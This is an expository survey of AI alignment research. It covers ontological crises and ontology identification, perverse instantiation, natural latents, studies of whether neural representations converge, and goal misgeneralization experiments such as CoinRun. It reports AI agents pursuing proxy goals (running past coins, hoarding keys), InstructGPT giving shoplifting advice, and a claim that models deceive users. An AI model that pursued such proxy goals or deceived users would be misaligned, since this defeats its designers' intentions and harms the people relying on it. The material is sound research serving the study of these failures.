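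A commenter objected that the kind of agent Armstrong had in mind could never abandon its ontology. If designers write an agent's prior (its initial probabilities for the possible worlds) and its utility function in the same vocabulary, the agent has no hypothesis outside that vocabulary to move to. It will either become more and more confused or, if the prior is rich enough, explain its new observations in the old terms. In both cases the utility function applies as before, unlike in de Blanc's paper, where the agent switches from one ontology to another. But the function may fail to correspond to the reality its designers had in mind.

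The same commenter doubted that an agent with almost no influence over its score would do nothing. The commenter thought it would more likely act for the sake of unlikely worlds where it did have influence, or gather resources to find out whether it did. Armstrong replied that he had meant an agent with no influence at all. AIXI-atomic fits the objection in both respects, since it explains quantum physics in atomic terms and then acts for the sake of a world that doesn't exist. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* also identifies the worst outcome as an agent that keeps using its old preferences.

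By this report's definition, AIXI-atomic does not have an ontological crisis, because it never replaces its ontology and its goal never loses its definition. The answer to all four diagnostic questions is no. The agent's concepts have not changed, and neither has the universe, which was never classical. Nobody trained the agent, so it can't have learned the wrong goal. An agent that searched less hard would still be aiming at the wrong universe, even if one calls the type-6 token a proxy for real carbon. The goal is misspecified because the people who wrote it had the physics wrong.

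There is a good case for calling it a crisis all the same. Suppose we let the agent believe in quantum universes but leave its utility constant over them. Its ontology is now broad enough, and its behavior is exactly what it was before. Suppose instead that we also rebind "carbon" to nuclei with six protons. Then it makes diamonds. The repair that works is the one an agent in an ontological crisis needs, and it seems arbitrary to put two agents under different headings when they make the same choices and need the same repair. (Applying the control test in this way is the reference's own step.)

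The misspecification is also unusual. Programmers can often fix a badly written goal by being more careful, for instance by adding an exception they forgot. In 1900, no definition of diamond, however careful, would have helped, because any goal about atoms outside the sensors would have ended up referring to the atoms around the giant computer. It seems best to say that the agent has a misspecified goal and that its designers have an ontology identification problem, which is Arbital's broader term for finding the things a goal refers to in whatever model an agent uses. "Ontological crisis" can then keep its narrow meaning.

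A commenter on Arbital's article calls the problem an artifact of the toy example. In the commenter's view, diamond is so simple that people are tempted to define it by hand in a fixed model of the world, which everyone agrees would not work for real goals. The commenter argues that an agent that learned from its perceptions what "programmer" means could use the same process to work out what a programmer is under a new physical theory, but accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

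The comment is persuasive about definitions written by hand, but it doesn't resolve the carbon-14 problem, because an agent that had learned the word "carbon" from examples in 1900 would have seen none that separated the possible meanings. The problem could also arise without new physics. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would probably have a map with several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would find more efficient ways to represent diamond long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks. Each improvement could break a goal that depended on the old representation.

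### Perverse instantiation

A goal can also fail when all of its terms refer correctly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, which he defines as a superintelligence satisfying the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In an example Pärnpuu takes from Bostrom's 2014 book, the goal is to make people smile, and the agent paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it might implant electrodes that produce the feeling.

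This agent knows what faces and smiles are, and its model of the world may be perfect. Giving it different physics would change nothing, whereas AIXI-atomic fails because "carbon" refers to the wrong things. A weaker search might help the smile-seeking agent, which could settle for telling jokes if it never thought of manipulating people's facial muscles. Perverse instantiation resembles a Goodhart effect in that respect, with smiles as the proxy for happiness.

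The diamond maximizer avoids this problem only because the thought experiment assumes that its designers want diamond and nothing else. If they had wanted diamonds for drill bits, an agent that rebound "carbon" correctly would still turn the Earth and everyone on it into diamond, which would be a perverse instantiation. AIXI with its pictures of diamonds is a closer match for perverse instantiation, because it too gets exactly what its goal specifies.

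Pärnpuu calls perverse instantiation the opposite of ontology identification. In ontology identification, the agent has to keep its goal the same while its model changes, whereas in perverse instantiation the goal has to change to better capture the original intention.

### Several problems under one name

In a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu argues that "ontology identification problem" is an umbrella term for several problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. Pärnpuu sorts them into changes of context and changes of granularity (a model's level of detail).

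One of the thesis's examples of changed context adapts de Blanc's corridor. An agent can move left and right along the second row of a four-by-four grid, and its goal is to reach the right end. Then the top row gains a fifth square. The agent's row is unchanged, but the right end of the world is now a square it cannot reach. Whether this matters depends on which right end the programmer meant, the row's or the world's. Pärnpuu suggests that an agent could simulate its goal with and without the added context and keep whichever model gives more success, though he admits that this assumes a measure of success that still applies after the change.

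Other changes of context are social. The meaning of "person" once excluded slaves in many places and may one day include other primates, and an agent would have to learn such changes from how people speak and behave. Arbital treats the question about chimpanzees as exactly analogous to carbon-14, while Pärnpuu separates personhood from physics because human behavior provides good evidence of what people mean by "person" but very little evidence about physics that people haven't discovered. This is a fair point about where an agent should look for evidence. But an agent that knows all about neutrons still has to find out what its programmers wanted, so carbon-14 isn't a question of physics alone.

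Pärnpuu also discusses "warrantless goals", which rest on a false belief about causes. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had believed that witches cause disease and had built a machine to eradicate disease by eradicating witches. Once the machine learned about bacteria, it would have nothing to rebind "witch" to, because witches of that kind don't exist, whereas carbon atoms do exist but turned out to have parts. Pärnpuu classes this as a fault in the original design that can lead to an ontology identification problem later. The machine should probably go back to the purpose behind the goal, which it can do only if its designers recorded that purpose.

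The diamond maximizer is a case of granularity, where the new model describes the same things in finer detail. Pärnpuu distinguishes three degrees of difficulty. The easiest cases have bridge laws, which state that something falls under a concept of the old theory exactly when it falls under a particular concept of the new one. His examples are the molecular theory of heat and the physical explanation of the chemical bond. Multiple realizability is harder, because one old concept corresponds to many different arrangements in the new model. Pain, for example, corresponds to different arrangements in the brains of humans and chimpanzees. The hardest cases are incommensurable theories, whose concepts have no logical connection. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he includes the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's here, because "mass" kept its name but changed its meaning.

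A bridge law between two models can be correct as physics and still not settle what an agent should make. "An atom is carbon exactly when its nucleus has six protons" looks like a bridge law, and Pärnpuu expects such laws to make the move between models straightforward, which would make the diamond maximizer one of the easy cases. For prediction the move is straightforward, because the number of protons fixes an atom's chemistry almost completely. But for a utility function, the law must also preserve whatever made carbon valuable, and carbon-14 satisfies the law even though it is heavier than ordinary carbon and decays.

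## Temperature: a concept that can survive a change of theory

The diamond maximizer had a problem because carbon was a basic object in its atomic model but isn't one in nuclear physics. Suppose programmers instead tell an agent to keep a sealed tank of helium at 20°C. The agent starts with classical physics, which treats the gas as a swarm of tiny balls, and later switches to quantum mechanics, which doesn't. Both theories treat temperature as a summary of an enormous number of particles rather than as a basic object, so this goal has a better chance of surviving the switch.

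Much depends on how the programmers define temperature. They might write the goal using the definition for a classical gas, where temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy per particle. But in quantum mechanics particles keep some kinetic energy even at absolute zero, so this definition fails at low temperatures. A safer definition uses the fact that all parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize this idea in *Natural Latents* and prove when a concept is certain to carry over from one model to another.

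### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who learn models of the same environment. Their models assign the same probabilities to observations but may explain them with different latents, or hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell apply their results to successive scientific theories, so Alice can stand for the agent's classical model and Bob for its quantum one.

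Call the observations X₁ and X₂. In the paper's gas example they are the low-level states of two separate chunks of gas. For a change of theory they should be something both theories describe, such as long records of instrument readings from each end of the tank, because the theories disagree about what a low-level state is. (This adjustment is the reference's own.)

A latent Λ mediates between the observations if they are independent once we know Λ:

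P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

A hot reading at the left end of the tank makes a hot reading at the right end more likely, but only until we know the temperature. After that, further details about the left end don't help us predict the right end.

A latent is redundant if we can work it out from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature also meets this condition, at least approximately, because a thermometer reads the same at either end. A latent that is both a mediator and redundant is called a natural latent.

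Each condition is easy to meet by itself. The complete record from the left end is a mediator, since it contains all the information the left end holds about the right. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant. A natural latent has to include everything the two ends have in common and nothing else.

### Why translation is guaranteed

The first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams that also cover approximate cases, but a short argument is enough for the exact case. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, and suppose we know M but R could still be 20 or 21, with equal probability. We can calculate R from X₁ or from X₂. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so with probability ¼ the first calculation gives 20 and the second gives 21. But the two calculations always agree, so R can have only one possible value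 once we know M.

This settles half of Alice's problem. Her temperature is redundant, and Bob's latents mediate because the paper assumes that each model fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Her temperature is therefore a function of his latents, even if he has no concept of temperature.

The second theorem is that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each of them mediates. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy. A concept that isn't natural may still be translatable into a particular model, but Alice can't count on that before she knows which model Bob has.

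For the agent with the helium tank, the theorem guarantees that there is a map from new states to old ones, the kind de Blanc had to fit numerically. It doesn't specify the map, and Wentworth and Lorell admit that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. But the old model already contains f₁, a rule for calculating the temperature from readings at one end of the tank. The agent could take a state of its quantum model, predict the readings at that end, and apply the old rule to them.

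So the agent replaces its ontology, but its goal stays well defined, and by this report's definition it has no ontological crisis. The carbon-14 problem doesn't entirely go away, though. The map gives the same temperature, and so the same value, to quantum states that the classical model could not tell apart. If the programmers would have cared about the difference, the map ignores it. (These applications to the agent are the reference's own.)

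### Two batches of a thousand coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare because they require a perfect constraint between the observations. Thermometers at the two ends of a real tank would give slightly different readings. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure how far a latent falls short of redundancy by the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about it after we see one of the observations. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and something we know for certain has 0.

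In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and finds the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is an exact mediator, because the two batches are independent once we know it. The median is approximately redundant, because both batches usually have the same median.

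The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips determine the probability of heads to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if that probability is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit. According to the theorem, once the bias is known, the remaining uncertainty about the median is at most twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation halves this bound.

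The median is not a natural latent, because if we know only that heads came up more often, the exact number of heads in the first batch still helps us predict the second. The example therefore illustrates the first theorem but not the guarantee of translation.

### What the theorem assumes about observations

Alice and Bob must agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. The theorem therefore covers only a change of vocabulary, since everything they use the vocabulary to explain stays the same.

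However, agents often change theories because the old one's predictions failed, as in de Blanc's corridor. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by requiring the models to agree only about some observations. Their theorem applies to a tank of helium at 20°C, because classical and quantum physics make nearly identical predictions about it, but not to helium near absolute zero, where the predictions are very different.

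The theorem also gives no guarantee once the situations shift. The rest of this part is this report's own inference. In the exact case, the same function still works after a mild shift, meaning one that makes some states more common but introduces none that the models had ruled out. In the approximate case, even a mild shift can make it fail. If Carol's coins all turn out to be fair, which her model always allowed, the two medians become unrelated and the error rises from 0.058 bits to about 1 bit, although nobody's concepts have changed.

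An average can also hide a rare but large failure. If, in one situation out of a thousand, the agent could not tell which of 1,024 equally likely temperatures was right, it would have 10 bits of uncertainty there, but the average would rise by only 0.01 bits. An agent that only observes the world might never notice, but one that acts could seek out that situation if it scored well there, which is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call an extremal Goodhart effect.

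Temperature stops being a natural concept when matter is far enough from equilibrium. In a working fluorescent lamp, the free electrons have a temperature of around 10,000°C, while the gas they move through is barely warm. "Keep the lamp at 40°C" could refer to the gas or to some average that includes the electrons. Even if the agent's physics is perfect, the goal is ambiguous because the lamp has no single temperature.

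### Do neural networks share concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks largely arrive at the same internal concepts. Much of the debate concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The studies below are framed as work on that hypothesis or on reusing tools between models, not on ontological crises. Treating two networks as the old and new models of one agent is this reference's interpretation.

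*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, which translates one model's text embeddings into another's. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models may give the same sentence unrelated lists. The researchers trained vec2vec on one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages, so it had no examples of the same text in both forms.

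Vec2vec maps both kinds of embedding into a shared space and out again. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that they misclassify. Vec2vec is also trained to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other model and back, much as de Blanc wanted his two maps to do, and to preserve similarities between pairs of texts. Removing any one of these parts reduced accuracy for the test pair of models from 91% to zero.

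The researchers counted a translation as accurate if the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates. Between models built on different underlying networks, accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%, while untranslated embeddings scored zero. High scores between models built on the same network mean little, because untranslated embeddings already scored 99% or more. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy ranged from zero to 72%. Training was unstable, and they kept the best of several attempts.

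Vec2vec had learned from encyclopedia passages and questions, and it was less accurate on hospital records. When it translated embeddings of those records between different underlying networks, its accuracy was only 1% to 60%. For one of the worst pairs, accuracy fell from 84% to 1%, but the average similarity between the translation and the correct embedding fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Hospital records are probably so alike that a translation can preserve their general meaning and still confuse one patient with another, which would be a serious error for someone whose goal concerned a particular patient.

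An agent that changes its own model is usually in a better position, because it can run both models on the same inputs. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models from three families on about 1,000 conversations to learn maps between their activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. Across 42 pairings, a prompt's mapped activations were the closest match to its real ones about 96% of the time.

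The researchers also tested whether a probe built for one model works on another. A probe is a simple program that reads a particular fact from a model's activations, in this case whether the model is giving a false answer. They mapped a second model's activations into the first model's space and applied the first model's probe there. De Blanc's translated utility function works the same way. The transferred probes scored between 0.66 and 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a modest result compared with the 96%. Some of the shortfall may come from the probes themselves, since a weak probe would score poorly even after a perfect translation.

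Steering vectors, which people add to a model's activations to change its behavior, also transfer between models. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) learned a simple linear map from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to one with 9 billion. They used it to transfer directions that make a model write in French, write in capitals or mention dogs. On most of the multiple-choice tasks they tested, the transferred vectors had much the same effect as vectors made for the larger model. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar transfers from small Llama 3 models to a larger one, and between GPT-2 models. Bello and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models that split text into the same units and learned from similar data. They also mention a concurrent study that found mixed or negative results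 for linear maps.

### Coarse agreement and fine agreement

Other researchers doubt that the convergence goes very deep. A common test checks whether an image model and a language model pick the same nearest neighbors for an item, such as a picture with its caption. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the two models shared 13.5% of an item's ten nearest neighbors in a collection of 1,024 items, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine distinctions.

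Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that larger networks can look more alike by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling which picture went with which caption and measuring how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and a standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so their contrast is hard to interpret.

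In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies disagree mostly because some of their tests are stricter than others. An item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024, which explains at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction by Gröger and colleagues can also remove a real trend, because they applied it to the best match among many pairs of layers. Whether networks converge overall therefore remains open.

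Fine distinctions often matter most for an agent's goals. A goal about animals in general would probably survive a move between models that share only broad categories, but a goal that depends on the difference between two similar animals might not. However, comparing an image model with a language model is a hard case. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models that both worked with images, or both with text, kept their agreement as the collection grew. An agent that keeps its sensors but changes its theory is more like one of those pairs.

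None of these studies tests whether the shared concepts are natural latents, which would require checking for mediation and redundancy. The networks also learned from broadly similar data about the same world, and none went through a change of theory.

### Are human values natural?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader idea that many different minds will come to use the same concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) says it is the main source of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI. Wentworth argues that if the hypothesis is badly wrong, an AI could not faithfully represent what people mean by their instructions, and nearly every technical plan for making it safe would fail. He thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

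Yudkowsky replies that an AI is more likely to share some kinds of human concepts than others. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and least on "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. For instance, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on how much effort the thinker needs to understand it, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He considers human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

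One commenter answers that an AI has to predict people, and people's values help explain what they do. Knowing the right answer to a math problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. Similarly, an AI may represent what people would value on reflection in order to predict what they say when they try to explain it. Another commenter suspects that people have no such definite values to represent, because what they pursue differs so much from what they say they value.

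In this reference's own comparison, the first commenter's argument seems strong against the claim that an AI would have no concept of human values, but weaker as a case for a natural latent. Temperature is redundant because every part of the gas has the same temperature. For values to be redundant, separate pieces of evidence would have to yield the same values. Evidence from two different years of one person's life might do so fairly well, but evidence from two people from different cultures often would not. An AI could still learn each person's values separately, as it could learn the separate temperatures of the electrons and the gas in a lamp, but "human values" would then have no single translation.

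In *Dialogue*, a 2026 online exchange, davidad and Gabriel debate whether there is a natural abstraction of goodness. Davidad thinks that language models came to grasp one between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In his view, the most efficient way for a model to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent. Gabriel replies that neither people nor models have found such an abstraction. He says that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how they are asked, and that they regularly deceive their users.

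Gabriel and Davidad try to agree on what evidence would settle the matter. Gabriel says that if morality were like calculus, there would be whole classes of moral problems with known solutions. Davidad points out that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and he predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. His evidence so far comes largely from long conversations with models. Gabriel distrusts that evidence because he thinks such conversations change the judgment of the person having them.

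Redundancy suggests a test that wouldn't depend on anyone's impressions. A model that had found a single concept of goodness should reach similar verdicts whichever language or culture the question came from. A commenter on the dialogue reports that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek moralized more about drug use when asked in Russian, and suspects that models may just repeat whatever view dominates in each language. This is an anecdote about old models, but researchers could repeat the comparison systematically with current ones.

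Even a perfect translation would leave open whether training can reliably aim an AI at a chosen goal when the AI has a concept that matches it. Yudkowsky suspects that most of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this question. Another commenter on the dialogue makes the same point about goodness, saying that a model may have an accurate concept of "good" and still not pursue it.

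## CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong learned goal

Researchers know exactly what the reward is for in a video game, so they can use one to study whether training gives an AI the intended goal. In CoinRun, the reward was for collecting a coin, but the trained agents ran past it.

### The experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates the levels, so their number is unlimited. The agent's character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, reaches the coin or has used 1,000 time steps, and only reaching the coin earns a reward.

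*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first reported the experiment, using an older name for goal misgeneralization. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a later version of this work. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin in its usual place. They then tested it on levels with the coin at a random spot within reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

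Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that picked at random among three ways of moving right. The random program presumably did this well because the coin often lies in the path of anything heading for the end. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin lay in view behind the agent while it kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

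Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. Agents trained with more of these levels ran past the coin to the end less often. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes these results informally, and a commenter there estimated that 2% was enough to cut the failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often, perhaps because they had learned that running right wasn't enough but were not yet skilled enough to do better.

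Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position less, placing it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The agent then collected coins wherever they were. So training doesn't have to cover every possible coin position, as long as reaching the coin sometimes differs from reaching the end.

### The actor and the critic

The agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which moves to reinforce, but the actor does not use them to choose moves.

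In the 2022 version of the paper, Koch and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. But the actor went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it.

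The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic assigned high value to the end wall, and the actor just moved right. Koch and colleagues call the actor's goal a proxy of a proxy, and note that an actor could go wrong like this even if its critic had learned the right goal. Anyone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do.

They suggest that training favors proxies that are simpler than the real goal or that come up more often. In another of their games, the agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although it could use only half. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it had.

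### Lost skill, wrong goal or wrong reward

An agent can also stop working in a new situation, as in Langosco and colleagues' example of a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by changing the contrast. This failure differs from goal misgeneralization in the harm it can do. An incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while one that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do far worse than an agent that moves at random.

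To measure the difference, Koch and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. In one, the agent is heading for a particular square, with some random steps. In the other, it is a "device" that responds in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of it. They constructed a path to where the goal had been during training, and the method assigned a probability of 0.9999 that it came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was only 0.07 for the path of an agent that had memorized one route and wandered when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

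Shah and colleagues add to the definition the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally take this to mean that it could learn to do so much faster than a system starting from scratch. They don't require the agent to represent a goal internally, as long as its behavior fits one.

Their definition therefore also covers language models. They gave one, Gopher, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which it had to ask the user for the missing values. They then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, and it asked what 6 was before giving the right answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

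A wrong reward can lead to the same behavior as a wrongly learned goal. Koch and colleagues distinguish the two by the agent's score. If the reward is misspecified, the agent does something unintended and scores well, whereas in goal misgeneralization it scores badly on the same reward that trained it. The CoinRun agent gets no reward for reaching the wall, so the reward was not at fault.

This check requires knowing what the training rewarded, which is not always clear. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on people's ratings, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions, so that it learned to be informative whatever the question. But the raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness and may have preferred such answers, in which case the model did what its training rewarded. One of its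 developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

### The control test

The control test gives the same result for CoinRun as for the mouse that ran to the corner. The failure goes away if we put the coin back at the end of the level or substitute an equally skilled agent that has learned to seek the coin.

The agent's concepts did not change between the end of training and the test, because the network's weights stayed the same. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network responds to an image.

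The reward came from the coin itself, so it was not a proxy either. Even if we call running right the proxy, pursuing it less hard would not make the agent look for the coin.

### Did the network lack a concept of the coin?

The network's concepts could not change while its weights were frozen, but it might never have had a concept of the coin. The coin and the end wall always appeared together in training, so the network could have scored well without telling them apart. If it did not represent the coin separately, it could not have learned a goal about the coin, and the failure would have started with that missing concept.

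The evidence on this is mixed. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an earlier CoinRun agent, argues that varied levels push a network to recognize the objects in them. jbkjr and Langosco used the study's tools on ordinary levels and found one feature, or pattern of activity, that clearly responded to coins. The coin also seemed to raise the critic's estimate. When the coin was placed elsewhere, it generally no longer raised the estimate, and several features responded to coins, but some of them also responded to buzzsaws or colored ground. They considered the results inconclusive.

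Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier study, commented that the levels with moved coins also came from a slightly different version of the game, which may have disturbed the network further. He suggested that a coin might lose its influence on the critic because the network's early layers respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or because its later layers give that response less weight. He thought both were probably happening. In the terms used here, a weaker response would point to a poor concept, and a lower weight would point to a wrong goal.

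A network can represent a goal and still not reliably pursue it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that searches mazes for cheese. In one layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded while the cheese was somewhere else, the agent behaved much as if the cheese had moved there. So the network used its representation of the cheese, but it also pursued other goals, depending on the context.

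The condition that Shah and colleagues added suggests a further test. If the CoinRun network had no concept of the coin, retraining it to seek coins should take almost as long as training a new one. Armstrong and colleagues used a remedy called concept extrapolation to produce an agent that turned back for coins after only 100,000 further training steps, compared with 200 million for ordinary training. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network already had most of what it needed.

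Even if the agent lacked a concept of coins, this was not an ontological crisis, because it never had a well-defined goal about coins to lose. The diamond maximizer is a closer comparison, since its vocabulary was also inadequate from the start. But its designers had ruled out nuclei, while nothing prevented the CoinRun network from learning to recognize coins. Putting the coin in a different place in a few levels was enough to make recognizing it useful.

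### Color, shape and color channels

Researchers can also misdescribe the goal an agent has learned. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so it seemed to have learned color rather than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied a version in which agents learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, and used smaller mazes so that they could train more than 1,000 agents.

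The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and selects its training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But many preferred the line when it was green, as though they had learned to pursue its shape.

The explanation is that the network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line with either grid. Against a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can detect a green line or a yellow gem but not a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that, on black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred red lines and the rest preferred green ones. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how the agents chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

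Some agents didn't fit the pattern. One preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may really have learned shape. The researchers also trained 512 agents to find a white line, all with the same reward and the same kind of levels. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled.

Many of these agents had goals that didn't fit the choice between color and shape. Someone who concluded that an agent sought yellow things would not have expected it to choose a green line over a yellow gem. This resembles the ontology identification problem in reverse (the comparison is this reference's own), because the researchers had to find words for the agent's concept, whereas the designers of the diamond maximizer had to find their own concept in the agent's model. A description of one agent's goal also may not hold for another agent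 that differs only in its seed.

### When revealing levels are rare

In ordinary CoinRun training, the coin is always at the end of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what happens when a few training levels put it elsewhere, as in the example of the mouse whose cheese is usually in the corner. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than C below the maximum on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment.

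Suppose reaching the cheese scores 1 and missing it scores 0. The cheese is away from the corner in 2% of the training mazes and 90% of the deployment mazes, so α is 0.02 and β is 0.9. One mouse always goes to the corner. Another always looks for the cheese but gets lost 3% of the time, whatever the maze. (The numbers are this reference's own.)

| | Average score in training | Average score in deployment | Worst expected regret |
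|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes to the corner | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Mouse that looks for cheese but sometimes gets lost | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Training for the highest average score favors the mouse that goes to the corner. If training accepts any score within ε = 0.05 of the best, it may produce either of these mice or a perfect one, which would score 1. Which one it produces in practice depends on which goals the network learns most easily, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

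The last column gives the regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the policy gets there:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the policy, V is its expected score, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training, the method with the adversary, searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. If the mouse goes to the corner, the adversary can always pick a maze with the cheese elsewhere, however rare those mazes were. The adversary can find no maze with regret above 0.03 for the other mouse.

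An adversary that sought the lowest score could pick mazes where the cheese is walled off, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Regret in such a maze is zero, because no policy could do better.

In practice the adversary has to find the distinguishing levels first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several methods in three grid worlds. In one the cheese was normally in a corner, in another it was normally on a dish, and the third was a version of the game with keys and chests. Ordinary training on randomly chosen levels led to goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, or about 1% in the world with the dish. They mention CoinRun as a case where 2% distinguishing levels prevented the failure, though by the commenter's estimate about a third of the failures remained.

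Training on high-regret levels worked better in most cases. In the world with the corner, all of these methods generalized correctly when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, which also edited levels to create similar ones, did well in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But it relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible score on each level, so only the agent's own score had to be estimated.

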